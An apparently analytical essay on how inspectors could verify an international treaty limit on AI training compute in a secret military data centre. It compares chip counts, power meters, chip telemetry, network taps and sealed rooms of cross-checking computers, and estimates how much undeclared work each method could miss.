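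Aguirre goes further in *Keep the Future Human*, counting every computation that could have affected the result. If a model prepared the data, the computation used to train that model counts too, as does the work of any model that helped train it. The count stops only where a person has significantly changed the input.

These broad definitions are harder to evade, but a device can count only what it observes. It could count data generation in its own hall, but it would need a record from another device for a model trained elsewhere. A workable treaty would probably count all generation on the site and restrict which outside models the host could use as teachers.

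*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives three reasons for leaving fine-tuning out of the compute total. The research that links a model's performance to its training compute is about pre-training. Fine-tuning usually adds little to the total, although for a small robotics model called Swift it took about twice as much compute as pre-training. It is also impractical to measure, because many developers may fine-tune the same model.

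Those reasons are stronger for company regulation than for a secret military run. A military that starts with a company's model may only fine-tune it, and would do so in a hall where the device could count the operations. Excluding fine-tuning from the count would also give the host an incentive to relabel other training as fine-tuning.

The Commission and Casper et al. both allow exceptions that depend on the purpose of the work. The Commission leaves out model tests and failed experiments. Casper et al. would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, if the developer justifies it in a report that others can audit. A sealed device cannot determine the purpose of the work, and a military would not want to explain that purpose to a rival.

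The same goes for recomputation of activations, the intermediate results that programs often discard to save memory and calculate again later. The Commission doesn't count the repeated work, which can add about a third to a run's computation. But the chips perform it like any other operation, so it would be simpler for the device to count everything they do during training. If negotiators thought this too strict, they could raise the limit.

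They also have to agree on number formats. Chips can represent a number with 16 bits or, less precisely, with 8, and they can usually perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second. Scher and colleagues give the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) bases a cost estimate on about 2,000 trillion operations per second, apparently for 8-bit arithmetic. If a treaty counted an 8-bit operation as half an operation, a host could perform twice as many under the same limit by switching formats.

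The Commission counts all operations equally. Scher and colleagues use the number of operations or its 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Both rules count an 8-bit operation as one, but Scher and colleagues would presumably count a 32-bit operation as two. Either rule would prevent a host from gaining an allowance by using lower-precision arithmetic.

### When counting chips is enough

Some halls are too small to break the limit, whatever the host does in them. No run can use more operations than the hall's chips could perform at their maximum rate:

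operations ≤ number of chips × peak rate × time

The Commission's formula for estimating compute from hardware multiplies the same three terms by utilisation, the share of the peak rate that the chips achieve. The upper bound assumes 100 percent utilisation.

Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP and each chip has a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second. In 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, 2,000 chips could perform at most 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about half the limit, so the inspector only needs to count the chips and the days. With 5,000 chips, the maximum is 1.3 × 10²⁵, and the inspector also needs evidence that average utilisation was below 77 percent.

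If 8-bit arithmetic doubles the peak rate, even 2,000 chips could just exceed the limit.

| Chips, for 30 days | Format | Maximum | Utilisation that would reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 16-bit | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | Impossible |
| 2,000 | 8-bit | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | 96 percent |
| 5,000 | 16-bit | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 77 percent |
| 5,000 | 8-bit | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 39 percent |

Real runs rarely approach the peak rate. The Commission assumes 50 percent of peak in its worked examples, and Clark assumes 40 percent for the faster chip. The 2,000 chips would therefore be very unlikely to exceed the limit, even in 8-bit arithmetic. But 5,000 chips at Clark's 40 percent would perform 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, so a competent team could exceed the limit without doing anything unusual. For a hall of that size, the inspector needs either a measurement of utilisation or proof that the chips did not use 8-bit arithmetic.

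Another advantage of the simple bound is that it needs no allowance for errors in measuring utilisation. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent. A treaty device that inaccurate could safely pass only readings up to about 7.7 × 10²⁴. A host could also do part of a forbidden run in a declared data centre and the rest in a hidden one, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests halving the threshold for each. This margin applies to the simple bound too.

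Scher and colleagues use the same reasoning to decide which chips don't need monitoring. They allow sets of up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

The bound applies to a whole run only if the calculation includes all the chips and the run's full duration. The 2,000 chips easily pass the check for a 30-day period, but they could perform 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in three months. The treaty would therefore have to limit how long a run may last, or the device would have to keep a running total.

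The hall must also be isolated. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together do one large training run. Scher and colleagues count chips in separate machines as one cluster if the connections between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if the chips work on the same job. Inspectors would have to check the cables that leave the building as well as the chips inside it.

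### What each answer reveals

A yes-or-no answer gives the inspector at most one bit of information on average, as much as the result of a fair coin toss. It usually gives less, because the inspector already expects one answer. If the inspector thinks there is a 99 percent chance that the run complied, the answer gives only about 0.08 bits on average.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that when a test outputs only pass or fail, the inspector has little room to extract secrets, even if the host can't see the test questions. This protects the model itself, which takes up many billions of bits, better than it protects the scale of a run, which a few bits can describe quite well.

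Suppose a run used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the inspector knows only that the figure is between 10²³ and 10²⁷. The inspector can choose each threshold after seeing the previous answer.

| Did the run exceed | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵? | No | 10²³ to 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁴? | Yes | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ |
| 3.2 × 10²⁴? | No | 10²⁴ to 3.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 1.8 × 10²⁴? | Yes | 1.8 × 10²⁴ to 3.2 × 10²⁴ |

Four answers narrow a range from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of about 1.8. In general, *n* answers narrow a range of *k* powers of ten to a factor of 10^(*k*/2ⁿ), which here is 10^(4/16).

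The inspector learns this much because each threshold depends on the answers before it. If the treaty had fixed four evenly spaced thresholds in advance, the answers could only have placed the run in one of five ranges, each covering a factor of about 6.3. A single threshold allows only two results. The treaty should therefore fix the thresholds and the number of questions before the device measures anything, and the device should be unable to accept new ones.

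An inspector could get round that rule by changing something other than the threshold. Asking whether the chips exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP in the first 15 days and then in the first 30 would reveal something about their speed. So would asking about half the hall and then all of it. If the device reported every week whether a run had passed 10²² FLOP, the date when the answer changed would reveal the pace of the work. The treaty therefore also has to fix the dates and the chips that each answer covers.

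This conflicts with a common recommendation to keep thresholds up to date. Casper and colleagues want regular revisions, and Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular reviews of the EU's threshold. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body could change the limits at once if delay would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. If new limits applied to runs that the device had already measured, each change would allow another question about the same run.

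One solution is for each run to keep the limit in force when it began and to receive only one answer, but a host could then rush to start a large run before a lower limit took effect. In a real emergency, the draft already allows the technical body to pause a monitored run without an answer from the device.

### Hiding the number of chips

Counting chips avoids measuring utilisation, but an inspector who counted 2,000 H100s would know roughly what they had cost ($60 million) and how much training they could do in a month.

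Some hosts might accept this. Scher and colleagues would require each state to submit a register of the location, type and number of its chips in all but the smallest clusters, and to update it at least every 90 days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes such information as less sensitive than what the chips are doing. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite the risk of attack.

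A host unwilling to reveal how many chips it has could pad the number, much as MIT's method pads a warhead with extra plates. Suppose the hall contains 240 sealed servers with room for eight chips each. The inspector assumes they are all full, for a total of 1,920 chips. Even in 8-bit arithmetic, that many could perform just under 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. The host may leave as many slots empty as it likes, and the inspector learns only that there are no more than 1,920 chips. The inspector would still have to confirm that a server can't hold a ninth chip or a faster type, perhaps by choosing a few servers at random for the host to empty and open.

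Padding does not work for a hall of 5,000 chips, because even the true number is too high for the simple bound. The chip count would have to go into the information barrier along with the utilisation measurements, and only the result of the comparison with the limit would come out. The inspector would then have to trust that the device had received data from every chip, which is harder to establish than the number of sealed boxes in a room.

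The electricity supply could reveal the number of chips anyway. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, or roughly a kilowatt per chip, so anyone who could read the meter could make a good estimate. The host could disguise the number by running heaters in the empty slots, at some expense. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect satellites to detect most facilities of that size by their cooling equipment, but a facility with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A host could plausibly hide the size of a small facility, but if it has 100,000 chips in one place, its rivals probably have a fair estimate already.

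## Measuring how much computation a run used

A hall with 5,000 chips could exceed a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month of ordinary work, so an inspector needs to measure the computation used as well as count the chips. Training gives off no radiation, but it leaves other traces because the chips draw electricity, keep records of their own activity and exchange data over cables.

Plutonium is easier to measure than computation because its atoms split at a fixed rate. A host can shield it but cannot make it emit fewer neutrons. The owner of a computer, however, can change how much electricity each operation takes by choosing a different program, data, number format or clock speed.

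*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that multiplying tables of numbers on Nvidia's A100 chip took between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. A chip that drew 240 watts for a day could therefore have performed anywhere from 10¹⁸ to 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. The number format made the most difference, changing the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. Multiplying zeros also took roughly half as much energy as multiplying the most demanding values. The researchers could not vary the voltage, which they expect would add a further factor of about 1.5.

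### From electricity to operations

Every operation takes some energy, so an energy meter reading still puts an upper limit on how much computation the chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a version of compute accounting that uses this limit. A device multiplies the energy the chips used by the number of operations they can perform per joule. If the result is well above the declared work, the host has to explain the difference. For a secret run, the host would make its declaration only to the device.

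Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much undeclared work such a check could miss. Suppose an A100 can perform 100 units of 16-bit work in some period and the host declares 42. The energy per operation depends on the data, so the inspector has to allow for up to 2.19 picojoules. If the data actually required only 1.10, the unused energy allowance would be enough for about 90 units of the least energy-intensive 8-bit work, which uses 0.51 picojoules per operation. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power draw would leave room for another 26. The resulting 116 units would just fit into the time left over from the declared work, because the chip can do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit.

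In the worst case, the meter could miss more work than the chip's entire 16-bit capacity, though this case is somewhat artificial because the hidden operations multiply zeros, which would not train anything. But in a real test, the team performed extra work equal to 41 percent of capacity while using no more energy than an honest run.

If the inspector repeats the declared work on its own chips and measures the energy, the worst case for hidden work falls from 116 percent of capacity to 34 percent. The inspector also needs to know the host's clock speed, which is tied to the voltage. Without it, the worst case stays near 100 percent. Nobody has a method ready for observing a host's clock, although an antenna beside the rack might work. If the hidden work also has to resemble a real layer of a language model, which took at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, the worst case is 7.1 percent.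 Ruling out the idle power of a cold chip lowers it to 5.9 percent.

The 5,000 chips can perform 1.3 × 10²⁵ 16-bit operations a month. If the A100 percentages applied to them, a meter alone could miss between 5 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which would make it nearly useless for enforcing a limit of 10²⁵. The 5.9 percent figure corresponds to less than 8 × 10²³ operations, which a treaty could allow for with a safety margin.

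The percentages may not apply, though, because they come from one chip model on one cluster, and the team read the energy from the chip's own counter. A separate meter on the power cable would also measure conversion losses and perhaps cooling. Nobody has worked out the equivalent bound for thousands of chips that share a power supply.

For training limited by arithmetic speed, *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) compares estimates of a chip's power draw, based on its utilisation, with measurements on real hardware. An inspector has the harder task of estimating operations from power draw, and the host may have a reason to mislead the inspector.

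### Accounting for chip-hours

Another version of compute accounting needs only a crude measurement. The meters show how many hours each chip was active, and the device calculates how many of those hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × best achievable utilisation)

Suppose the 5,000 chips were active for all 30 days, or 3.6 million chip-hours, and the host declares 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Each chip can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. If the best achievable utilisation is 50 percent, the declared work accounts for 3.33 million chip-hours. The other 270,000 chip-hours could perform about 4.8 × 10²³ more operations, so the hall stayed well below 10²⁵ operations.

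The result is only as accurate as the utilisation figure. If the host's engineers could reach 60 percent, the hall could have performed 1.8 × 10²⁴ undeclared operations. The inspector could assume 60 percent as a precaution, but an honest host that needed the whole month for its declared work would then have to account for about 820,000 chip-hours.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that utilisation ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the code. It recommends estimating the best achievable utilisation from similar jobs on similar clusters, or from theoretical models. It also suggests that inspectors could help an inefficient host improve its code, though a military would presumably decline this help.

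Utilisation here counts only the operations a model needs. If the treaty also counts the operations used to recompute activations, the device has to add them to the total.

A host that did not want to declare any work could leave its chips idle for part of the month. Even at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the 5,000 chips would need 23 days to reach 10²⁵ operations. If they were idle for eight days out of 30, they could perform at most 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in the other 22. Chips that appear idle might still be doing some work, but based on the A100 figures, uncertainty about idle power could hide language-model work worth only about 5 percent of capacity, or 2 × 10²³ operations over eight days. The host would lose about a quarter of its computing time, and the inspector would still need evidence that the chips did not use 8-bit arithmetic.

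An electricity meter on the unit that supplies each server is probably enough to measure chip-hours. Measuring individual chips would be more precise but would require changes to thousands of servers. A few standard meters could cover an entire building, but they would also count the electricity used by cooling and other equipment. In every case, inspectors would have to check that no power reached the chips by an unmetered path.

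### Recognising training by its power draw

If a device could distinguish training from other work, only the training hours would count. If the 5,000 chips had trained for 400 of the month's 720 hours, they could have performed at most 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations in that time at their peak 16-bit rate. Several experiments in 2026 have tested the idea, with better results than Scher and Thiergart expected, though on a small scale.

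For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it was not trained on. Training stood out mainly because power drops briefly in each step while the chip updates the model's parameters, a task limited by memory speed.

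They then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, even with no examples of that disguise to learn from. It caught the fourth, which mixed small updates into a stream of inference, 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief drop in power raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

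A classifier of this kind needs examples of forbidden work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that learns from permitted work instead, much like template matching. The method records the chip's supply current during permitted work and later raises an alarm when the current looks different. In a day of testing, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted operation, but the chip was busy for only half an hour of that time. The test used a single chip and a very small model, with 168 million parameters.

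As with warhead verification, the weak point is the reference. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the reference recordings, the alarm was on almost constantly while the chip was idle, so an inspector would have noticed the mistake. Adding training to the recordings was worse, because eighteen five-second stretches of it, mixed in with 340 stretches of permitted work, made the device miss one form of hidden training completely without any extra false alarms. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the reference recordings and then test the device with training that closely resembles what a host might hide. They would also need recordings from several days, because a device using a reference made in a few minutes on one day rejected 29 percent of the same permitted work on other days.

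Current probes on individual chips would be intrusive in a classified hall. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ask whether one meter for the whole building could detect training instead. In large training runs, all the chips calculate and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The rhythm drifts, so the team tracks it with a method borrowed from sonar. The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

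The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the method detected at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, disguised training took between 93 and 267 percent more computation to reach the same quality. A host would struggle to find that much spare capacity if an inspector was also counting chip-hours.

This study used only simulated power data, and the team did not consider a battery large enough to smooth out the building's power draw completely. Other machinery with a similar rhythm could also trigger the alarm. The result is encouraging, but someone needs to repeat it at a real data centre.

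The host has reason to worry about what the raw recordings could reveal. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers recovered the architecture and even the parameters of neural networks from the physical emissions of the chips that ran them. Two readings a second from a whole building would reveal far less, but they would still show roughly how many chips it held and when they were busy. The rhythm of the chips' activity also depends partly on the size of the model. The recordings therefore need an information barrier as much as a gamma-ray spectrum does.

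### Records kept by the chips

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips have provided for several generations, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. They collected these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy.

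They also spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. The hardest disguises to catch came from an evader who could study the classifier's inner workings, and the classifier caught 43 to 87 percent of those it had not seen before. It caught at least 99.6 percent of disguises spread across several chips, which is promising for a treaty because a run anywhere near 10²⁵ FLOP needs thousands of chips.

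None of the nine readings is a count of operations, so a device would have to estimate the total from utilisation or hours of training. The readings do not include the model or its data, but memory use and hours of activity give some idea of the model's size and the schedule of the work.

The larger problem is that the host's software reads the counters. It could invent the numbers, or replay a recording of permitted work while the chip did something else. Gargiulo and Kulp argue that no improvement to the classifier can fix this. Rahman and Tajdari agree that their results depend on signed readings, unmodified monitoring software and counters the host cannot alter. An outside power meter could catch some forgeries. Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop computer's reported power with readings from a smart plug, and a treaty device could do the same with better equipment, but this would check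 only one of the nine readings.

With suitable hardware, a device could count operations directly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a security processor for each AI chip. Whenever the chip passes on a result, such as a piece of a model, the processor attaches a signed receipt showing how much computation was used to produce it.

The receipts must record where the operations came from, or the device would count some of them twice. Suppose two chips load a model that has already taken 10²² operations to train, and each trains it for another 10²⁰. Each receipt shows a total of 1.01 × 10²² operations. Adding the two totals gives 2.02 × 10²², but the model that combines both chips' work took only 1.02 × 10²².

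According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, on-chip methods could eventually have the smallest margins of error. The inspector would also need to know that the host had not withheld any receipts. The chips could keep a tamper-resistant count of the receipts they had issued, or the inspector could compare the chip-hours on the receipts with the total from the electricity meters.

Current chips are probably not secure enough for this. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security features in 2024. Replacing four million chips, roughly the number Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. Adding a separate security processor to existing chips would be cheaper, but both sides would still have to trust it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

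*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using less direct evidence of large-scale training: the number of chips, their steady use at close to peak rate, and distinctive patterns of communication between them. Some of this evidence could come from network switches instead of the chips.

### Taps on the cables

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. On an optical cable, it can be a simple splitter that diverts part of the light. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes a scheme in which the tap records the time and a commitment, or fingerprint, of the data, while the host keeps the data itself. The inspector later picks some of the fingerprints at random, and the host must supply the matching data to a secure checking system.

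A tap could sit in one of three places. A tap at the edge of the data centre would record the programs and data going in and the results coming out. A tap on the storage network would record which data and models the chips loaded, and when they saved their work. A tap between the chips would record the intermediate results of the training.

The number of operations in a run cannot be calculated from traffic alone. In the simplest way of training on many chips, each chip has a copy of the model and works on its own share of the data, and after each step the chips exchange corrections to the parameters. The size of this exchange depends on the number of parameters, not on how much text the chips have processed. Suppose a tap records a million exchanges for a model with 100 billion parameters. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the run used 3 × 10²⁴ operations if each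 step covered 5 million tokens, which is well under the limit, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ if each step covered 20 million, which is over it.

Taps on the storage network could help fill this gap by measuring how much data the chips read, although data that the chips generated themselves might never pass through storage. The inspector would otherwise rely on the host's declaration and check it against the fingerprints by recomputing sampled pieces of the work. The taps would then serve mainly to catch a false or incomplete declaration.

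Taps can also miss traffic that stays below the level where they are installed. Chips in the same rack increasingly communicate over copper cables, which are much harder to tap than optical ones. Some of Google's systems connect more than 9,000 chips in a single group, and Cankaya points out that an entire leading-edge training run could take place inside such a group without its traffic reaching a tap outside it.

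A tap could expose more of the host's secrets than a power meter could, because the parameters, training data and intermediate results all pass through the cables it taps. If the tap sends out only fingerprints of this data, most of that risk is removed. The host could check every bit that leaves by splitting the tap's outgoing cable and comparing the output with fingerprints calculated from its own data.

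### What taps would cost

Taps at the edge are cheap because little data crosses it. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 chips answering users' questions would send out less than one gigabit per second, which an ordinary network card could handle. Even with 100 times the expected traffic, the tapping equipment for a data centre of 200,000 chips would cost about $885,000. For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 1 data centre cost about $9.3 billion. A classified training hall would probably send out even less data, since it would have few outside users.

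Optical taps between the chips would cost an estimated 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the data centre's total cost, depending on which cables the inspectors choose. For a data centre as expensive as Colossus 1, that is $19 million to $140 million. Taps on the storage network would add 0.3 to 0.5 percent. One person made these estimates, and nobody has installed the equipment for this purpose, so the true figures could be quite different. But they would have to be many times higher before cost became the main objection.

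Several engineering questions are still open. Splitting a beam leaves less light for the receiver, and engineers do not yet know whether every link could tolerate the loss without amplification. Some data centres use a type of optical fibre that has no suitable amplifier, so the host would have to replace equipment on those links. Tapping copper links would require help from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters, and production could not start for at least a year. If traffic is encrypted, the host must also be able to produce the original data later, which adds to the difficulty.

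The volume of data is a problem too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that a single tap between servers or chips could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the taps would have to take random samples, and the two sides would have to agree on how many. Cankaya considers the most pressing question to be how much information a host could still smuggle past taps at the edge, for instance in the timing of messages. Cankaya's estimate is roughly 100 bits per second, which nobody has tested on real traffic.

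The basic technology exists. The German stock exchange uses dozens of similar devices to record trades precisely, and a German company makes related hardware for classified networks. Cankaya recommends starting with a small demonstration on inference.

Taps would collect far more evidence than a compute limit requires. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that the extra evidence is necessary because a total in FLOP is too coarse to expose secret development or to enforce other rules, such as a ban on certain uses. That may be right for a broad AI treaty, but a military that has agreed to disclose one yes-or-no answer about one total is unlikely to accept a record of every calculation, even one containing only fingerprints, if a cruder measurement would be enough.

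The best starting point for an existing classified hall is probably to combine sealed electricity meters, a limit on chip-hours and a generous safety margin. This requires no new chips and captures relatively few secrets. Taps at the edge would add a useful check at little cost. Counting operations directly would be better than either, but the hardware for it does not yet exist in a form both sides could trust.

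| | Power meters and other analog sensors | Records kept by the chips | Network taps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they record | Electricity use over time | Counters, or signed totals of operations | Times and fingerprints of data on the cables |
| How this becomes a figure | Energy per operation, or active hours multiplied by peak rate | Direct count with secure hardware, otherwise an estimate | Declared work, checked against sampled traffic |
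| Error | One A100: 41 to 116 percent of capacity could go unnoticed, or 5.9 percent under the best conditions | Potentially very small, but unlimited if the host can forge the records | No general estimate; misses traffic inside racks and large groups of chips |
| Secrets in the raw record | Scale and schedule; at high sampling rates, possibly the model's architecture | Scale, schedule and a rough idea of the model's size | Anything that crosses the cable, including the model and its data |
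| Works with existing chips | Yes | Counters do; secure counting needs new or added hardware | Yes on many optical links; copper needs manufacturers' help |
| Tests so far | Single chips, and a simulated data centre | 1,404 runs on nine chip models, with counters the testers trusted | Similar devices in finance, but no AI pilot |

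## Processing the evidence without a chip both sides must trust

Sealed meters can measure how long a hall's chips were busy, but the inspector needs the host's records and a way to check them to know what the chips were doing. Checking the records requires fast computers with access to the host's secrets. The circuits in a warhead verification device that both sides could plausibly inspect have a few hundred or a few thousand parts and are far too slow to repeat a step of AI training.

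Cankaya concludes from the nuclear laboratories' three decades of attempts that rivals should stop trying to build electronics they both trust. Instead, Cankaya proposes that each side bring computers it trusts itself, and that the two sets of computers check each other's results. The only parts both sides would have to inspect, such as glass fibres and enclosures, contain no logic.

Cankaya cites the warhead instruments CIVET and TRIS as precedents for a closed room in which computers analyse secret data and release only an agreed result. They are good precedents for the room, but both relied on a single set of electronics that host and inspector were supposed to trust, and Cankaya's design does not.

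### Fingerprints through glass

Cankaya and colleagues give the most detailed plan for collecting the evidence. Their tap sits at the edge of the data centre and uses glass splitters to copy the light in each cable. The simplest splitter is two fibres with their glass cores fused so that some light crosses from one to the other. Either side can examine a splitter under a microscope, or pull one out at random and take it to a laboratory.

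The inspector's device sends only fingerprints of the traffic out of the building, and the host checks them through a splitter on the outgoing fibre. The device might still hide a message in the timing of its pulses or in small changes to the light, so the host receives the fingerprints and resends them with its own laser at times it chooses. Because the host could alter them on the way, another splitter returns a copy of the host's signal to the inspector's device, which compares it with what it sent. The device doesn't send the time of each fingerprint, since the last digits of a timestamp could carry a secret. Instead, each side records when the fingerprints arrive.

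The host could also try to smuggle out the results of undeclared work in packet header fields that the sender can fill with almost any number. To prevent this, the tap overwrites these fields with random numbers that neither side can control. Each side's device commits to a number before seeing the other's. Both then reveal their numbers, and the tap combines them digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. If the host's number is 1011 and the inspector's is 0110, the result is 1101.

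Taps at the edge of the building would not be enough to verify a compute treaty. Cankaya and colleagues designed them to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving, and say they don't directly prevent the work. A military that trains an oversized model has broken the treaty's limit even if the model never leaves the building. The inspector would therefore still need meters on the chips or taps on the cables between them.

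### Inside the sealed room

The next stage takes place in a room inside the host's data centre whose only outside connections are a few fibres that both sides monitor. The inspector chooses fingerprints at random and sends its choice in through a one-way link. The host must supply the matching data, a description of the work that produced it, and whatever the computers need to repeat that work, such as the model, the type of chip and the software versions. If the data is missing or doesn't match its fingerprint, the host fails the check.

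Cankaya recommends at least three groups of computers in the room, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. The groups should come from different suppliers and share as little software as possible, so that one hidden flaw can't affect them all. Every group receives the same data, checks the fingerprints and repeats the work. A verdict leaves the room only if the groups agree, and it passes through the same arrangement of splitters and retransmission as the fingerprints.

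The inspector's computers in the room read the host's secrets unencrypted. The host can accept this because those computers can send out only a verdict, and only if the host's own computers have produced the same one. No secret data leaves the building, even in encrypted form.

Repeating AI work quickly takes AI chips, which are too complex for an inspector to be sure of, even when it buys them itself. Cankaya proposes putting a small, simple computer in charge of each fast one. The small computer passes on the inputs but withholds the result that the host claimed, so a tampered chip can't simply return that result. The small computer then compares the fast computer's result with the claimed one, which is easy. An earlier system called TrustGuard used a related idea, with a simple circuit that checks a complex processor's work before letting any output through. The prototype's circuit took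 only 3,543 lines of hardware code.

To check a compute limit, the room's computers could add up the operations in all the host's records, compare the total with the limit, and rerun a random sample of the work to test whether the records are true. The room would then release a single yes or no.

### What 300 checks can show

Suppose a share *p* of the host's records is false and the inspector checks *n* of them at random. If every check of a false record exposes it, the chance of catching at least one is

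1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a fraction *p* of the records are false, each check has a 1 − *p* chance of landing on a true record, and a cheating host escapes detection only if every check does. When 1 percent of the records are false, the chance that 300 checks all miss them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So after 300 clean checks, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the records are false. Cankaya gives the results for other numbers of checks.

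| Checks | Chance of catching 1 percent false records | Chance of catching 0.1 percent | False share ruled out with 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 percent | 10 percent | 2.95 percent |
| 300 | 95 percent | 26 percent | 0.99 percent |
| 1,000 | 99.996 percent | 63 percent | 0.30 percent |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100 percent | 95 percent | 0.10 percent |

The number of records does not appear in the formula, so a larger hall needs no more checks than a small one.

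The hall with 5,000 chips in the earlier example runs for 30 days at 40 percent utilisation. The host's records show 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about half the limit of 10²⁵. If each record covers ten seconds of the whole hall, there are 259,200 records, and each covers the same computing capacity. (If some covered much more capacity than others, the host could falsify the largest ones.) If 300 checks find no false records, probably fewer than 1 percent of the records are false. Even if the chips ran at full speed during all the periods those false records cover, they performed at most 1.3 × 10²³ unrecorded operations. That brings the total to at most 5.3 × 10²⁴, still well below the limit.

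A clean check shows that repeating the declared work gives the recorded result, but not that the chips did nothing else in those ten seconds. At 40 percent utilisation, they had 60 percent of their capacity to spare. Over the month, that spare capacity amounts to 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to take the hall over the limit.

The inspector has to close this gap with the chip-hour accounting described earlier. If the chips could not exceed 60 percent utilisation, they could have done at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in the spare time, and the hall still complied. Using 8-bit arithmetic would double that figure to 5.2 × 10²⁴ and bring the total to just over 10²⁵. The host would need to rule out hidden 8-bit work or leave some chips switched off.

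The checks needn't take much computing. Three hundred intervals of ten seconds add up to 50 minutes of the hall's time, or about 4,200 chip-hours, which a room with 100 chips of the same type could repeat in 42 hours. An inspector who refused to use the host's type of chip, and imitated it in software, might need far more. One expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated that imitating an AI chip takes around 10,000 times as much computing as using one. At that rate, the 300 checks would take 42 million chip-hours, more than ten times as many as the training run. The inspector would have to check much smaller pieces, or use the host's type of chip and withhold the claimed answers. Cankaya, who has demonstrated imitation for a model with 4 billion parameters answering requests, is more optimistic about it because the software only has to reproduce the order of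 the arithmetic.

### Why training is harder to repeat

Most of this design assumes a data centre that answers users' requests. The request, the model and the answer completely describe each calculation, and a group of a few hundred chips can do it without using the rest of the data centre. Little data crosses the group's boundary, so a tap there can record all of it.

In training, each chip's next calculation depends on results from all the others. The inspector can either draw the boundary around the entire hall and see little of what happens inside, or tap the cables between the chips and get only random samples.

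The room also needs the exact state of the model just before the step it is repeating. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), calculate that one copy of a 405-billion-parameter model's parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes, so copies from 100 consecutive steps would take up 81 terabytes. A large data centre can store that easily, but a run may have hundreds of thousands of steps. If the inspector can choose any of them, the host must either keep every copy or save one occasionally and rerun the training steps from the nearest earlier one.

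Rounding causes more trouble because chips round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. On a chip that kept three digits, 100 + 0.4 would round to 100, and adding another 0.4 would leave it at 100. Adding the two 0.4s first would give 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 would round to 101. During normal training, chips add numbers in whatever order they arrive, so an honest host that repeats a step may get a slightly different answer.

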